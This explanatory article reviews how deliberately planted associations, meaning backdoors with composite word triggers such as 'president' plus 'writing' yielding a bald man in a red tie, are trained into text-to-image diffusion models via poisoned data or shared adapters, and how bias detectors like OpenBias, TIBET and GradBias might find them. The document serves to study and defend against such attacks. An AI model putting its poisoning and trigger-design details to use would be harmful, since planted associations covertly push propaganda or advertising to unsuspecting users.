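# Detecting deliberately planted associations in text-to-image models, and telling them from natural biases

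## What separates a planted association from a natural bias?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E 3, produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. No prompt specifies every detail of the picture. Someone who types "a president writing a letter" has not chosen the president's age, hair or clothes, so the model fills these in from patterns in its training images. An attribute here means a visible feature that the prompt did not ask for, such as baldness or a red tie.

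Text-to-image models can generate some attributes much more often than anyone would want. The usual cause is unbalanced training data, which gives the model a natural bias, a skew that nobody intended. But someone can also deliberately train a model to add an attribute, typically when certain words appear in the prompt, and this is called a planted association. Open-set bias detectors, such as OpenBias, already search for skewed attributes without a predefined list. Whether such tools can detect a planted association and tell it from a natural bias depends on which differences between the two are visible from outside the model.

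In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Naseh, Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models (trained them further on a smaller set of images) so that prompts with both "president" and "writing" tended to produce a bald man in a red tie. The picture still shows a president writing, so a user who checks it against the prompt finds nothing missing.

### From a prompt and noise to a distribution of images

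Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, the procedure adds random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its estimate a little at a time until a clean image remains. A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. The denoising network takes these numbers as input at every step, so the image depends on the prompt.

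*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) writes image generation as I = G_θ(t, z), where t is the prompt, z the noise, θ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and I the image. The same prompt with new noise gives a different image, so each prompt corresponds to a distribution of images. The claim that a model draws presidents who are writing as bald is therefore about how often it does so, and a single such image can't establish it.

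The basic measurement is the attribute rate, the share of images for a prompt or group of prompts that show the attribute. An auditor estimates it by generating many images and counting. If the true rate is 50%, a sample of 100 images has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 has one of about three. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) aimed for 100 usable images per prompt in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, their work on the origins of gender bias. Naseh and colleagues generated 1,000 images to test a single prompt, and 20 for each of 300 prompts to get an average over varied wording. The rate for one prompt can be extreme while the average over many prompts with the same key words is moderate, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

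Counting red ties in 6,000 pictures by hand is tedious, so auditors usually use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The auditor asks it, for example, whether the man in each picture is bald, then tallies the answers. Naseh and colleagues checked their VLM, LLaVA, against human judgement on 500 images. The two agreed on 97.6% of images for a racial attribute and on 90.4% for an added item. Both found the item in 73.4% of images, because LLaVA's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. A VLM can thus give an accurate overall rate and still be wrong about a fair number of individual pictures.

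A CLIP alignment score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP has two encoders, one for text and one for images, that map both into the same vector space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's. It is a poor measure of anything the prompt leaves open, since a bald president at his desk fits "a president writing a letter" about as well as one with a full head of hair. On prompts with both trigger words, Naseh and colleagues' poisoned version of Stable Diffusion XL scored 19.7 and the clean version scored 19.8.

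### One definition for two origins

Cai and colleagues define the bias between a concept c and an attribute a as

Bias(c, a) = P(a | c) − P_desired(a | c)

Here P(a | c) is the rate of attribute a over prompts that contain c, and P_desired(a | c) is what that rate should be. Cai and colleagues describe this desired distribution as clean and non-biased, which treats two different standards as one. A model can be clean, in the sense that nobody has tampered with it, and still be far from unbiased.

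In the running example, the measured bias depends heavily on which standard the auditor chooses. For prompts with both words, Naseh and colleagues found the bald president with the red tie in 64.6% of images from their poisoned Stable Diffusion XL and in 12.0% from the clean one. If the auditor thinks 2% would be about right, the bias is 0.626 for the poisoned model and 0.10 for the clean one, so both count as biased. If the auditor instead takes the clean model's behaviour as the standard, the poisoned model scores 0.526 and the clean one scores zero by construction. The formula then compares a model with a reference model that the auditor believes to be unpoisoned.

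Neither choice brings intent into the calculation. A third model, whose owner fine-tuned it in good faith on the press archive of one bald president who liked red ties and posed mostly at his desk, could well reach 64.6% too. Every term in the formula would then have the same value as for the poisoned model, and a detector that flags all pairs above some threshold would flag both models or neither. Naseh and colleagues use the same measure, which they call the bias rate, for unintended bias in a clean model and for the attack's success in a poisoned one.

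So the difference is a matter of history, of where the association came from, and an auditor has only the traces of that history to go on. For natural bias there is now direct evidence about the origin. LAION-400M is a public collection of some 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in its images. For words such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they computed the share of women among the single-gender images whose captions contained the word. They then computed the share of women in the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated for the same word. A straight-line fit from the first share to the second accounted for 63 to 64% of the variation between words. (Both models trained on subsets of a larger sister collection, LAION-5B, so the comparison is with similar data and not with the very same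 data.)

The link is strong but leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Girrbach and colleagues suggest indirect co-occurrence, non-linear effects and amplification by the model itself as likely sources of the rest. An attribute rate that the training data do not predict therefore does not by itself show tampering. The evidence is also limited to gender. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words co-occurred with people they had labelled as non-white.

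An offensive association is also not a sign of malice, because web data can produce one without anybody planning it. In the same dataset, people whom the classifier labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as expected from their overall share.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data without further assumptions about the attack. The research it describes made progress by assuming that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data. Much of this literature concerns image classifiers, and it is unclear how well the assumption applies to image generators, where some natural associations are very strong.

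### With a trigger and without one

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. Here, a trigger means the word or words in the prompt that activate a planted association. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, also covers triggers hidden in the starting noise, which an ordinary user never types. It sorts backdoor effects into five types: a fixed image, a patch on the image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. The writing president is closest to an added object, since everything the prompt asked for stays in the picture.

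NIST's glossary entry for "trojan", a near-synonym of backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal use, so that nobody sets it off by accident and grows suspicious. Some earlier attacks on image generators fit this definition, including one that used an emoji as a trigger, but "president" and "writing" do not. The published version of the work, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), describes triggers as common word sequences that innocent users may activate inadvertently. This is deliberate, because the attack aims to show propaganda or advertising to people who never asked for it. An auditor's ordinary test prompts might therefore hit the trigger by luck, but the auditor has no odd character to search for.

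"President" plus "writing" is also a composite trigger, meaning that it combines two or more ordinary words and works fully only when all of them are present. With only one of the words, the model should behave more or less normally, although the planted content sometimes appears slightly more often. An auditor who generates images of presidents giving speeches and clerks writing memos could therefore see almost no sign of the planted association.

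Other planted associations need no trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a company that seeks exposure by adding its new logo to some of the images in an attractive dataset and sharing the dataset online. Models that users train on it draw the logo on backpacks and other objects, whatever the prompt. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) covers associations both with and without triggers. Some of its models shift towards McDonald's, Starbucks or Coca-Cola when the prompt contains "burger", "coffee" or "drink". Its "extreme bias" models can skew the output whether or not a trigger is present.

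A planted association with no trigger is always active, so strictly speaking it is not a backdoor. It should be easier to notice than a triggered one, because almost any batch of images will contain it. But it may be harder to recognise as deliberate, because it lacks the abrupt dependence on particular words that would look strange in a natural bias. Single-word triggers can also be ambiguous. A model that nobody has tampered with might show a burger in McDonald's packaging fairly often, because images on the web do.

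*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, 2025) describes a plug-in module that adapts its changes to each prompt. There may then be no single attribute to count, which would make the attribute rate, which most methods in this field rely on, less useful.

### Where planting can happen, and what an auditor can inspect

Naseh and colleagues list four threat settings: poisoned samples on the open web, a tampered model on a sharing platform, a malicious insider, and the company that runs the service. An auditor's position is much the same in the last two, so there are three cases to consider.

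At the earliest stage of a model's development, an attacker puts images and captions online and hopes that a developer's crawler collects them. If the developer publishes the training set, an auditor can search it for the source of a suspicious association. The annotations by Girrbach and colleagues could help, since they include a machine-written description of each detected person, often with hair and clothing. In principle, one could count how many images of presidents writing show a red tie. Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for image-caption pairs that matched their own combinations of triggers and attributes and found too few to mount an attack. If such pairs are naturally that rare, a model that strongly associates the triggers with the attributes would at least call for an explanation.

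Checking the training data has practical limits. LAION distributes links rather than images, and the copy that Girrbach and colleagues collected in September 2022 was already missing about 9% of the original pairs. The poisoned share can also be tiny. Naseh and colleagues still measured a raised rate when it was 0.2% of the training set. Many developers publish no training data, which leaves the auditor with only the outputs and, for an open model, the weights.

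Platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai host thousands of shared fine-tuned models, many in the form of LoRA adapters, small add-on files that modify a base model. *When LoRA Betrays* demonstrates a backdoor inside such an adapter. An auditor of a shared model can read its weights and generate as many images as the budget allows. Often the base model is public too and can serve as the reference model. However, the fine-tuning data are usually missing, and an uploader who planted something has a strong incentive to misdescribe the data.

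The least evidence is available when the provider itself, or an insider there, plants the association. An outsider who can reach the model only through a paid interface sees only its outputs and has no untouched version to compare them with. Only an auditor admitted by the provider or sent by a regulator could examine the weights and data. A planted association need not be malicious, however. Naseh and colleagues note that the same technique could correct a bias, for example by making images of key professions more representative. A provider that trains its model to draw more female professors has planted an association, and a perfect detector would report it.

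As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a planted visual association in an image generator outside research. The real poisoning incidents that NIST documents involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from new input after release. NIST adds that poisoning is difficult to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training.

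Malicious uploads to model platforms have so far run hostile code on users' computers, and none has been confirmed to contain a planted association. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, reported a repository with over 200,000 downloads that imitated an OpenAI release and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines. The German news site heise online, in *Hugging Face*, covered models that opened a remote command line on the victim's computer. A malware scanner can look for such code, whereas a planted association consists of ordinary-looking weights. The two incidents show that strangers' uploads can reach many machines before anyone objects. It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a confirmed case is, since a successful planted association would look to users like another natural bias.

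## How do open-set bias detectors work, and what do they assume?

If a planted association looks to users like another natural bias, tools that search for natural biases are the obvious place to start. Most earlier audits of image generators measured a short, fixed list of attributes, usually gender, age and skin tone, so they would miss an association with something like a red tie. Open-set detectors generate the list themselves. D’Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024) believe their tool, *OpenBias*, is the first to do this at large scale. Two related tools from the same period, TIBET and GradBias, differ from it in parts of their design.

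OpenBias first uses a language model to read captions and propose biases that an image generator might have. The generator under test then produces images from the same captions. Finally, a VLM answers a question about each image, and the spread of its answers gives a severity score.

### Proposing biases from captions

The captions come from public collections of photographs. OpenBias passes each one to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, along with instructions and some worked examples. For each bias it proposes, the language model returns a name, a set of classes (the possible answers) and a question. In an example from the supplement to *OpenBias*, the caption "A picture of a doctor" leads to the bias "person gender", with the classes male and female and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?". It also leads to "person age", with the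 classes young, middle-aged and old.

D'Incà and colleagues worried that examples they wrote themselves would steer the language model towards their own ideas of bias, so they first ran it on a few captions and used its output as the worked examples.

Because the language model handles each caption separately, its proposals are noisy, and the same bias can appear under several names. OpenBias merges biases that share at least 75% of their classes and drops any bias proposed for fewer than 30 captions. The second rule removes odd guesses, but also any genuine bias that the model proposes for too few captions.

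OpenBias also filters out captions that already state the attribute being tested. If the prompt is "An image of a large dog", images of large dogs are not evidence of bias. OpenBias first uses the language model to check whether the caption answers the question. It then removes captions that contain a class name or one of its synonyms, which it finds in ConceptNet, a public database of how words relate to each other. D'Incà and colleagues found that the two checks together worked better than either alone. The filter applies to one bias at a time, so the large dog caption can still be used to test for bias in dog breed.

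### From images to a severity score

For each remaining bias, OpenBias picks 100 captions at random and generates ten images from each, for a total of 1,000 images. The VLM, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, receives each image with the question and the list of classes, and picks one class. It can also answer "unknown", for instance when the generator has failed to draw the person in the caption, and OpenBias leaves these answers out of its statistics. OpenBias needs only prompts and images, so an auditor could also use it on a model behind a paid interface.

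The result for one caption t is a set of shares. If C is the set of classes for the bias, the share p(c | t) is the fraction of that caption's images for which the VLM chose class c. D'Incà and colleagues call this the context-aware measurement. They also compute a context-free, or pooled, version, which averages the shares over all captions for the bias:

p(c) = average over captions t of p(c | t)

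Either set of shares can go into the same formula for severity:

severity = 1 + (Σ p(c) log p(c)) / log |C|

Here |C| is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all of them. The entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), measures how evenly the images spread over the classes. It reaches its maximum, log |C|, when every class has the same share. Severity is one minus the ratio of the entropy to this maximum, so it is 0 when all classes are equally common and 1 when every image falls into the same class.

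Suppose a model draws ten doctors, nine of them men and one a woman. In base 2, the entropy is −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.469. The maximum for two classes is 1, so the severity is 0.53. The score rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Split of ten images | Severity |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–4 | 0.03 |
| 7–3 | 0.12 |
| 8–2 | 0.28 |
| 9–1 | 0.53 |
| 10–0 | 1.00 |

The score is the same whichever class dominates, so nine women and one man would also give 0.53. OpenBias reports the majority class separately. The score also depends on how many classes the language model proposed. If nine of the ten doctors are old, one is young and none is middle-aged, the entropy is still 0.469, but the maximum for three classes is 1.585. The severity is then 0.70, although the images still split 9–1.

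Ten images per caption is also a small sample. A model that draws men and women with equal probability will still split 9–1 or 10–0 on about 2% of captions, and its average severity per caption will be about 0.08. A high score for a single caption is therefore a reason to generate more images before drawing any conclusion.

Pooling reduces this noise but can cancel out real effects. If one caption yields only men and another only women, each has a severity of 1, while the pooled severity of the pair is 0. The pooled score can never exceed the average of the per-caption scores, because mixing distributions never makes them less even on average. D'Incà and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL's bias for "motorcycle type" was much stronger in the context-aware measurement than in the pooled one, which suggests that the model consistently draws one type of motorcycle for a given scene but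 a different type for other scenes. "Bed type" scored high on both measurements, so the model seems to draw the same type of bed in every scene.

### What OpenBias found, and how far people and classifiers agree

D'Incà and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL. They took captions from Flickr30k, which has 30,000 photographs with five captions each, and from COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. From COCO they kept only the roughly 123,000 captions that mention a single person. The Flickr30k captions led the tool to find more biases about objects, while the COCO captions led it to find more about people.

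Some of the biases were familiar: Stable Diffusion XL drew only men for "A traffic officer leaning on a no turn sign". Others had received little or no attention before, such as the model's tendency to draw yellow trains, quarter horses (an American breed), people in formal clothes and laptops with an Apple logo. It also drew Black children for "Small child hurrying toward a bus on a dirt road". Bias scores were broadly similar across the three versions of Stable Diffusion, though somewhat higher for XL.

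The laptop example is the most relevant to planted associations. Covert advertising could also make a brand's logo appear unrequested, but here the logo appeared in a standard model, presumably because Apple laptops are common in photographs of people working in coffee shops. OpenBias can thus detect this type of attribute, but an auditor couldn't tell from its output whether someone had planted it.

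D'Incà and colleagues checked the VLM's answers against FairFace, a classifier for gender, age and race. On Stable Diffusion XL images generated from COCO captions, LLaVA agreed with FairFace on 92.8% of images for gender, 72.3% for age and 55.9% for race. LLaVA did best overall among the VLMs they tried, although two others were slightly better on gender. LLaVA and FairFace produced similar overall proportions for gender and age. For race, their proportions differed more on XL images than on real photographs, so a severity score for race deserves less trust than one for gender.

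In a second check, D'Incà and colleagues compared OpenBias's gender results for 36 professions with figures published by Gandikota and colleagues, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (one gender only). The average difference was 0.20, which the supplement to *OpenBias* describes as high alignment. That seems generous, given that the two scores were close for nurses (0.94 and 0.99) but far apart for cooks (0.00 and 0.82) and doctors (0.23 and 0.78, or splits of about 62–38 and 89–11). Differences in the prompts and images may explain part of these gaps.

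The comparison with human judgement used 15 biases and 390 images. For each set of ten images generated from one caption, 55 participants named the majority class and rated the strength of the bias from 0 to 10, giving 2,200 valid responses in total. Their average ratings differed from OpenBias's severity scores by 0.15 on average, presumably after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. OpenBias picked the same majority class as the participants in 67% of cases. Some disagreement is natural when a split is close to even, but with disagreement in a third of cases, a person still needs to check the images.

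OpenBias also works on existing images. D'Incà and colleagues ran it on StyleGAN3, a face generator that takes no prompt, and on FFHQ, the photographs it was trained on. Neither set of images had captions, so they used LLaVA to write them. The generator exaggerated some skews in its training data, including those for race, smiling and nose piercings, while others, such as hair colour, stayed closer to the training data. The same comparison could show an auditor which of a model's skews its training data don't explain, if the developer releases the data.

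### TIBET's altered prompts

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, preprint December 2023, published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024) starts from a single prompt instead of a collection of captions, which may suit an auditor who cares about a particular prompt. The tool uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to list "bias axes" that might matter for the prompt, such as gender, culture or facial expression. GPT-3.5 then writes counterfactual prompts, each of which changes the original along one axis. For "a philosopher", one counterfactual specifies a Native American philosopher. The image generator produces 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual.

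A VLM called MiniGPT-v2 answers questions about every image, and TIBET counts the words in the answers. It compares the counts for the original prompt, w, with those for a counterfactual, w′, in a Concept Association Score:

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

The sums run over the words, or concepts, in either set. The score is 1 if the two sets of images have identical counts and 0 if they share no concepts. When a model's default philosopher resembles the Greek counterfactual far more than the Native American one, the prompt has a cultural bias. TIBET measures how unequal the scores along an axis are by their mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average distance from their mean. It then divides this by the largest MAD possible for that number of counterfactuals, so the result runs from 0 to 1.

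The ten doctors can serve as an example if we count only the words "man" and "woman". Suppose the prompt for male doctors gives ten men and the one for female doctors gives ten women. The original set, with nine men and one woman, has a CAS of 9/11 = 0.82 with the male set and 1/19 = 0.05 with the female set. The mean is 0.44, and each score is 0.383 away from it. Dividing that by the largest possible deviation, 0.5, gives a normalised MAD of 0.77. The OpenBias score for the same pictures is 0.53, so the two measures can't be compared directly, even though both run from 0 to 1.

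Unlike a single tally, comparing word counts across whole sets of images can reveal attributes that nobody asked about. Chinchure and colleagues list the most frequent concepts for each prompt, and the list for the philosopher prompt included "man" and "serious". However, TIBET needs many images. A prompt with five axes and three counterfactuals per axis requires 16 sets of 48, or 768 images.

Chinchure and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 picks the right axes for 100 prompts. Crowd workers saw ten possible axes for each prompt and marked those that might cause a bias. They accepted 90% of the axes that GPT-3.5 had chosen (a precision of 0.90). Recall, the share of people's axes that GPT-3.5 had also chosen, was 0.87 for societal biases such as gender and ethnicity but only 0.54 overall, so it must have been below 0.54 for non-societal links. Chinchure and colleagues call these links "incidental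 correlations" and give the example of a computer programmer who wears glasses. A president's red tie would be another example.

Across prompts with two or more societal biases, MAD correlated moderately with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.51. A version that compared CLIP vectors of the images instead of counting concepts reached only 0.07. VLM errors seem to have a limited effect on the scores. Chinchure and colleagues estimated that 18% of the VLM's answers were wrong, and in a simulation this error rate changed CAS by about 5% and MAD by about 13%. The simulation assumed that errors were independent between images. A VLM that consistently misreads one attribute would distort the scores more, because averaging over many images does not remove a consistent error.

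### GradBias and the influence of single words

Neither tool identifies the word that causes a bias, which for a backdoor would be the most useful clue. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to the OpenBias pipeline to find that word. After the generator draws an image, a VLM or CLIP scores each class, and GradBias takes the class with the highest score, for example "male". It then computes a loss, which measures how far the scores are from a confident answer of "male", and works backwards through the image generator to find how much the loss would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. This sensitivity is the gradient, and its absolute size is the word's influence. GradBias repeats the calculation as the generator removes noise and averages the results.

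GradBias requires the generator's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed service. But it needs very few images. Its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 48.5% with one image per prompt and 48.7% with ten.

To measure accuracy, D'Incà and colleagues needed to know which word in each caption was truly influential, so they adapted a procedure from *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*. For each of 391 captions, covering 11 biases, they generated ten images from the full caption, then removed one word at a time and generated ten more images for each removal. The word whose removal shifted the class distribution most counted as the correct answer. If words tied, all of them counted. They excluded words such as "the" and words that name the bias directly, such as "person" for "person gender".

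GradBias ranked the correct word first for 48.7% of captions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 48.0% on version 2 and 44.3% on XL. Random choice scored between 36% and 38%, partly because captions are short and ties are allowed. The best alternative for each model, which asked a language model or LLaVA whether a word influences the bias, scored between 39% and 45%. GradBias is therefore modestly better than the alternatives, but still wrong more than half the time. Some of these apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the ground truth. With ten images per caption, a single image changes a share by ten percentage points, so chance must sometimes decide which word seems most influential.

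In the prompt "A chef in a kitchen standing next to a counter with jars and containers", GradBias picked out the word "chef". When D'Incà and colleagues replaced it with "person", Stable Diffusion XL went from generating mostly men to mostly women. Trains had various colours when the prompt contained "passenger train" but were mostly yellow when it contained "cargo train". Replacing "person" with "teenager" in a prompt about a laptop in a coffee shop produced more laptops that looked like MacBooks. Ordinary words can change attributes they don't mention, even in a model with no known tampering. An auditor who finds that one word switches on an attribute therefore has good reason to look further but no proof of a backdoor.

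### Work since 2024

*BiasConnect* (2025) extends TIBET's use of counterfactuals to the links between biases. It changes a prompt along one axis, such as gender, and measures how the distribution along another, such as age or ethnicity, shifts. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) continues this work, focusing on corrections for one bias that make another worse. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) introduces a score for how strongly a particular pairing of an object and an attribute activates a bias. This is closer to the structure of a composite trigger than GradBias, which only scores words individually.

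Later work has used language models to propose biases from captions for systems other than image generators. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) applied this method to vision-language models, using GPT-4o to produce 12,848 candidate attributes from Flickr30k captions. *Open-DeBias* (2025) built a large test set for question-answering language models in a similar way, with an average of nine bias categories per caption. *HoloFair* (2026) still uses normalised entropy as its basic measure of diversity, but returns to a fixed list of gender, age and race.

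*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed criticism of OpenBias, which is that it can only find biases tied to the captions it receives. For example, given the caption "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", OpenBias generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but these had no answer because the generated images showed no person. The method in *MineTheGap* compares the images with varied descriptions of the same scene, and it flagged the missing person and the location instead.

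Cohen and colleagues also ranked professions by bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the ranking with US employment statistics. Using CLIP as the image-text model, their method had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the statistics, against 0.64 for OpenBias. Two other image-text models gave 0.63 and 0.62, about the same as OpenBias, so the advantage depends on which model is used.

Their method also searches for prompts that reveal bias instead of relying on a given set, and so does the method in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025). Cai and colleagues used OpenBias as the baseline for their own detector of deliberately planted biases.

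### What the designs take for granted

OpenBias, TIBET and GradBias were designed for natural biases, and many of their design choices make sense only under certain assumptions. Six of these assumptions matter for planted associations.

1. The bias can be guessed from the caption. In all three tools, the list of possible biases comes from a language model that has seen the text but none of the images. An attribute that the words don't bring to mind gets no question, however often it appears. TIBET's overall recall of 0.54 suggests that this happens regularly even with natural biases.

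2. The captions cover the prompts that matter. OpenBias tests a random 100 captions per bias and ignores any bias with fewer than 30. For a composite trigger, at least one caption must contain all the trigger words. If one caption in a thousand did, a random sample of 100 would include such a caption only about 10% of the time. TIBET accepts any prompt, which leaves it to the user to choose the right one.

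3. The proposed classes include the attribute. The VLM in OpenBias must pick from the list that the language model wrote. If the classes for "person attire" are formal and casual, a red tie counts as formal and disappears into the total. TIBET is less exposed to this problem because its VLM can answer in its own words, but it too asks only about the proposed axes.

4. Pooling captions loses nothing important. The context-free score averages over all captions for a bias. If an attribute appears in 2% of images for 99 captions and in every image for the hundredth, the pooled rate is just under 3%. The context-aware score avoids this, at the price of relying on ten images. Chinchure and colleagues likewise warn that averages over prompts can mask a bias.

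5. An even distribution is the ideal. The severity formula gives 0 only when all classes are equally common. That is a defensible standard for the gender of doctors but an odd one for baldness or red ties. With the classes "red tie" and "no red tie", a model that draws the tie in 2% of images has a severity of 0.86, and one that draws it in 50% has a severity of 0. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) instead measures bias against a reference distribution, much as the formula from Cai and colleagues does. This works for rare attributes but requires someone to supply the reference.

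6. Nobody is hiding the bias. A random sample of everyday captions and a language model's knowledge of common stereotypes are sensible ways to find biases that arose by accident. D'Incà and colleagues and Chinchure and colleagues validated their tools on standard versions of Stable Diffusion, where they had no reason to suspect sabotage. Someone who plants an association chooses both the words and the attribute, and need not choose a pair that any stereotype connects.

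## How do poisoned models behave when measured?

How badly these assumptions fail depends on what a poisoned model draws. The most detailed measurements come from the B² study, which is also the source of the writing president example. The study exists in several versions. *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) gave results for five word pairs and reported over a million generated images. A revised preprint added a sixth case that reuses "president" and "writing", with a yellow wall as the planted attribute. The attribute rates for the first five cases agree between the two preprints to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The abstract of the version that Naseh and colleagues presented at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2025 gives the total as over 200,000 images.

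### Four rates for each word pair

Each composite trigger in the study joins a noun with a verb or an adjective. Naseh and colleagues measured how often the planted attribute appeared when the prompt contained both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. For each condition with one or both words, they generated 6,000 images, 20 from each of 300 prompts split evenly among short, medium and long. They then used LLaVA to answer a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it showed a top hat, and repeated the measurements on an unpoisoned model for comparison.

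The table gives the rates in per cent, with the poisoned model first and the clean model second. The first five rows come from the first preprint and the last from the revision.

| Words | Attribute | Stable Diffusion version | Neither word | First word only | Second word only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president + writing | bald, red tie | XL | 0.0 / 0.0 | 18.6 / 8.5 | 1.0 / 0.3 | 64.6 / 12.0 |
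| doctor + reading | dark skin | 2 | 7.7 / 7.3 | 33.9 / 16.6 | 31.1 / 9.8 | 80.8 / 18.2 |
| Einstein + writing | top hat | 2 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 13.4 / 7.8 | 6.4 / 5.4 | 47.4 / 6.9 |
| Chinese + eating | old person | XL | 14.1 / 12.2 | 42.6 / 32.1 | 29.8 / 23.1 | 68.8 / 44.0 |
| professor + cinematic | woman | XL | 7.0 / 6.4 | 59.7 / 14.7 | 38.0 / 15.8 | 68.5 / 8.6 |
| president + writing | yellow wall | 2 | 6.8 / 6.8 | 20.4 / 19.4 | 22.9 / 20.4 | 50.2 / 13.5 |

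In every row, poisoning raises the rate most when both words are present. For the bald president with the red tie, the increase is 53 percentage points with both words, 10 with "president" alone, less than one with "writing" alone and zero with neither. The yellow wall is even more specific to the pair, with an increase of 37 points for both words and at most 2.5 for either word alone. With neither word, no rate rises by more than two points, so an audit on unrelated prompts would find almost nothing.

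A detector can't use one fixed threshold for all attributes, because a natural bias can appear about as often as a planted association. The clean version of Stable Diffusion XL drew an old person in 44.0% of images for "Chinese" and "eating", a natural bias, while the poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 drew Einstein in a top hat, a planted association, at a rate of 47.4%. Only the clean model's rate for the same words distinguishes the two kinds of association.

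Finding the right words takes the most work in an audit. If the auditor already knows them and has a reference model, most of these associations are easy to confirm. For example, the auditor could generate one image from each of 20 varied prompts about presidents writing. At the rates in the table, a poisoned model would show the bald man with the red tie in at least eight of the 20 images in more than 99% of such tests, while a clean model would do so in about one test in 700. Confirming the association with an old Chinese person would take closer to 100 images from each model, because clean models also produce that image so often.

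### How far to trust the figures

Comparisons between the poisoned and clean models are more reliable than comparisons between the columns. Some of the prompts with only one of the words came from real users of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4 write all the prompts with both words because real ones were too scarce. Part of the difference between one word and two may therefore come from the style of the prompts. This could explain some of the odd results for clean models, such as the yellow wall appearing in about 20% of images when the prompt had either word alone but in only 13.5% when it had both.

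The figures for prompts with neither word need more caution. These prompts seem to come from PartiPrompts, a public collection of over 1,600 prompts on varied subjects, and many of the pictures presumably show no people. If so, the 6.4% for women in the clean model does not mean that the other 93.6% showed men. The first preprint also lists the same alignment score, 22.125, for both clean models on these prompts. Two models would be unlikely to match to three decimal places, so the clean rates in that column may all come from one model.

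The check of LLaVA against human judgement covered only skin colour and the top hat. In the skin colour sample, people counted the attribute in 89.0% of images and LLaVA in 87.4%. Nobody seems to have checked its answers about age, baldness, ties or walls. LLaVA was noticeably less reliable on age than on gender in the tests by D'Incà and colleagues, so the row for old people is probably the least certain. But a consistent error would affect the poisoned and clean models alike, so it couldn't easily produce a gap of 50 points.

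The number of images also makes the rates look more precise than they are. If all 6,000 images were independent, the margin of error around 64.6% would be about 1.2 percentage points. But the 20 images from each prompt tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where all 20 always gave the same result, the study would have only 300 independent observations and the margin would be about 5.4 points. The large gaps would still be clear, but the rise from 0.3% to 1.0% for "writing" alone might not be distinguishable from chance.

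### How much a single word gives away

Some planted associations appear even when the prompt contains only one of the trigger words. In the most striking case, the poisoned model drew a woman in 59.7% of images when given "professor" without "cinematic", compared with 14.7% for the clean model. Adding "cinematic" raised the poisoned model's rate only to 68.5%, so "professor" was almost a trigger by itself, although the model was meant to respond to the pair.

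"Doctor" and "reading" also leaked, by 17 and 21 points. Einstein's top hat leaked by only six points with "Einstein" and one with "writing". The noun doesn't always leak more, since "reading" and the yellow-wall version of "writing" both leaked more than their nouns. An auditor who tests single words would have a good chance of noticing the professor and doctor associations, some chance with the president, and very little with the yellow wall. The leak also depends on how the model was trained, so a small leak is weak evidence that a suspect model is clean.

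Averaging can also hide the leak. The revised preprint's main results average the rates for the two single-word conditions. This makes little difference for the yellow wall, because the two rates are similar. For the bald president, the average of 18.6% and 1.0% is 9.8%, close to the clean model's rate for "president" alone. An appendix still gives the separate rates, but an auditor who recorded only such averages could easily overlook the word worth investigating.

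An auditor would also need to recognise the leak as a problem, and a standard fairness audit might not flag it. Suppose every professor who isn't a woman is a man. With the word "professor" alone, the two-class version of OpenBias's severity score would be 0.40 for the clean model and 0.03 for the poisoned one. The poisoned model would be rated less biased because its professors are closer to an even split between men and women.

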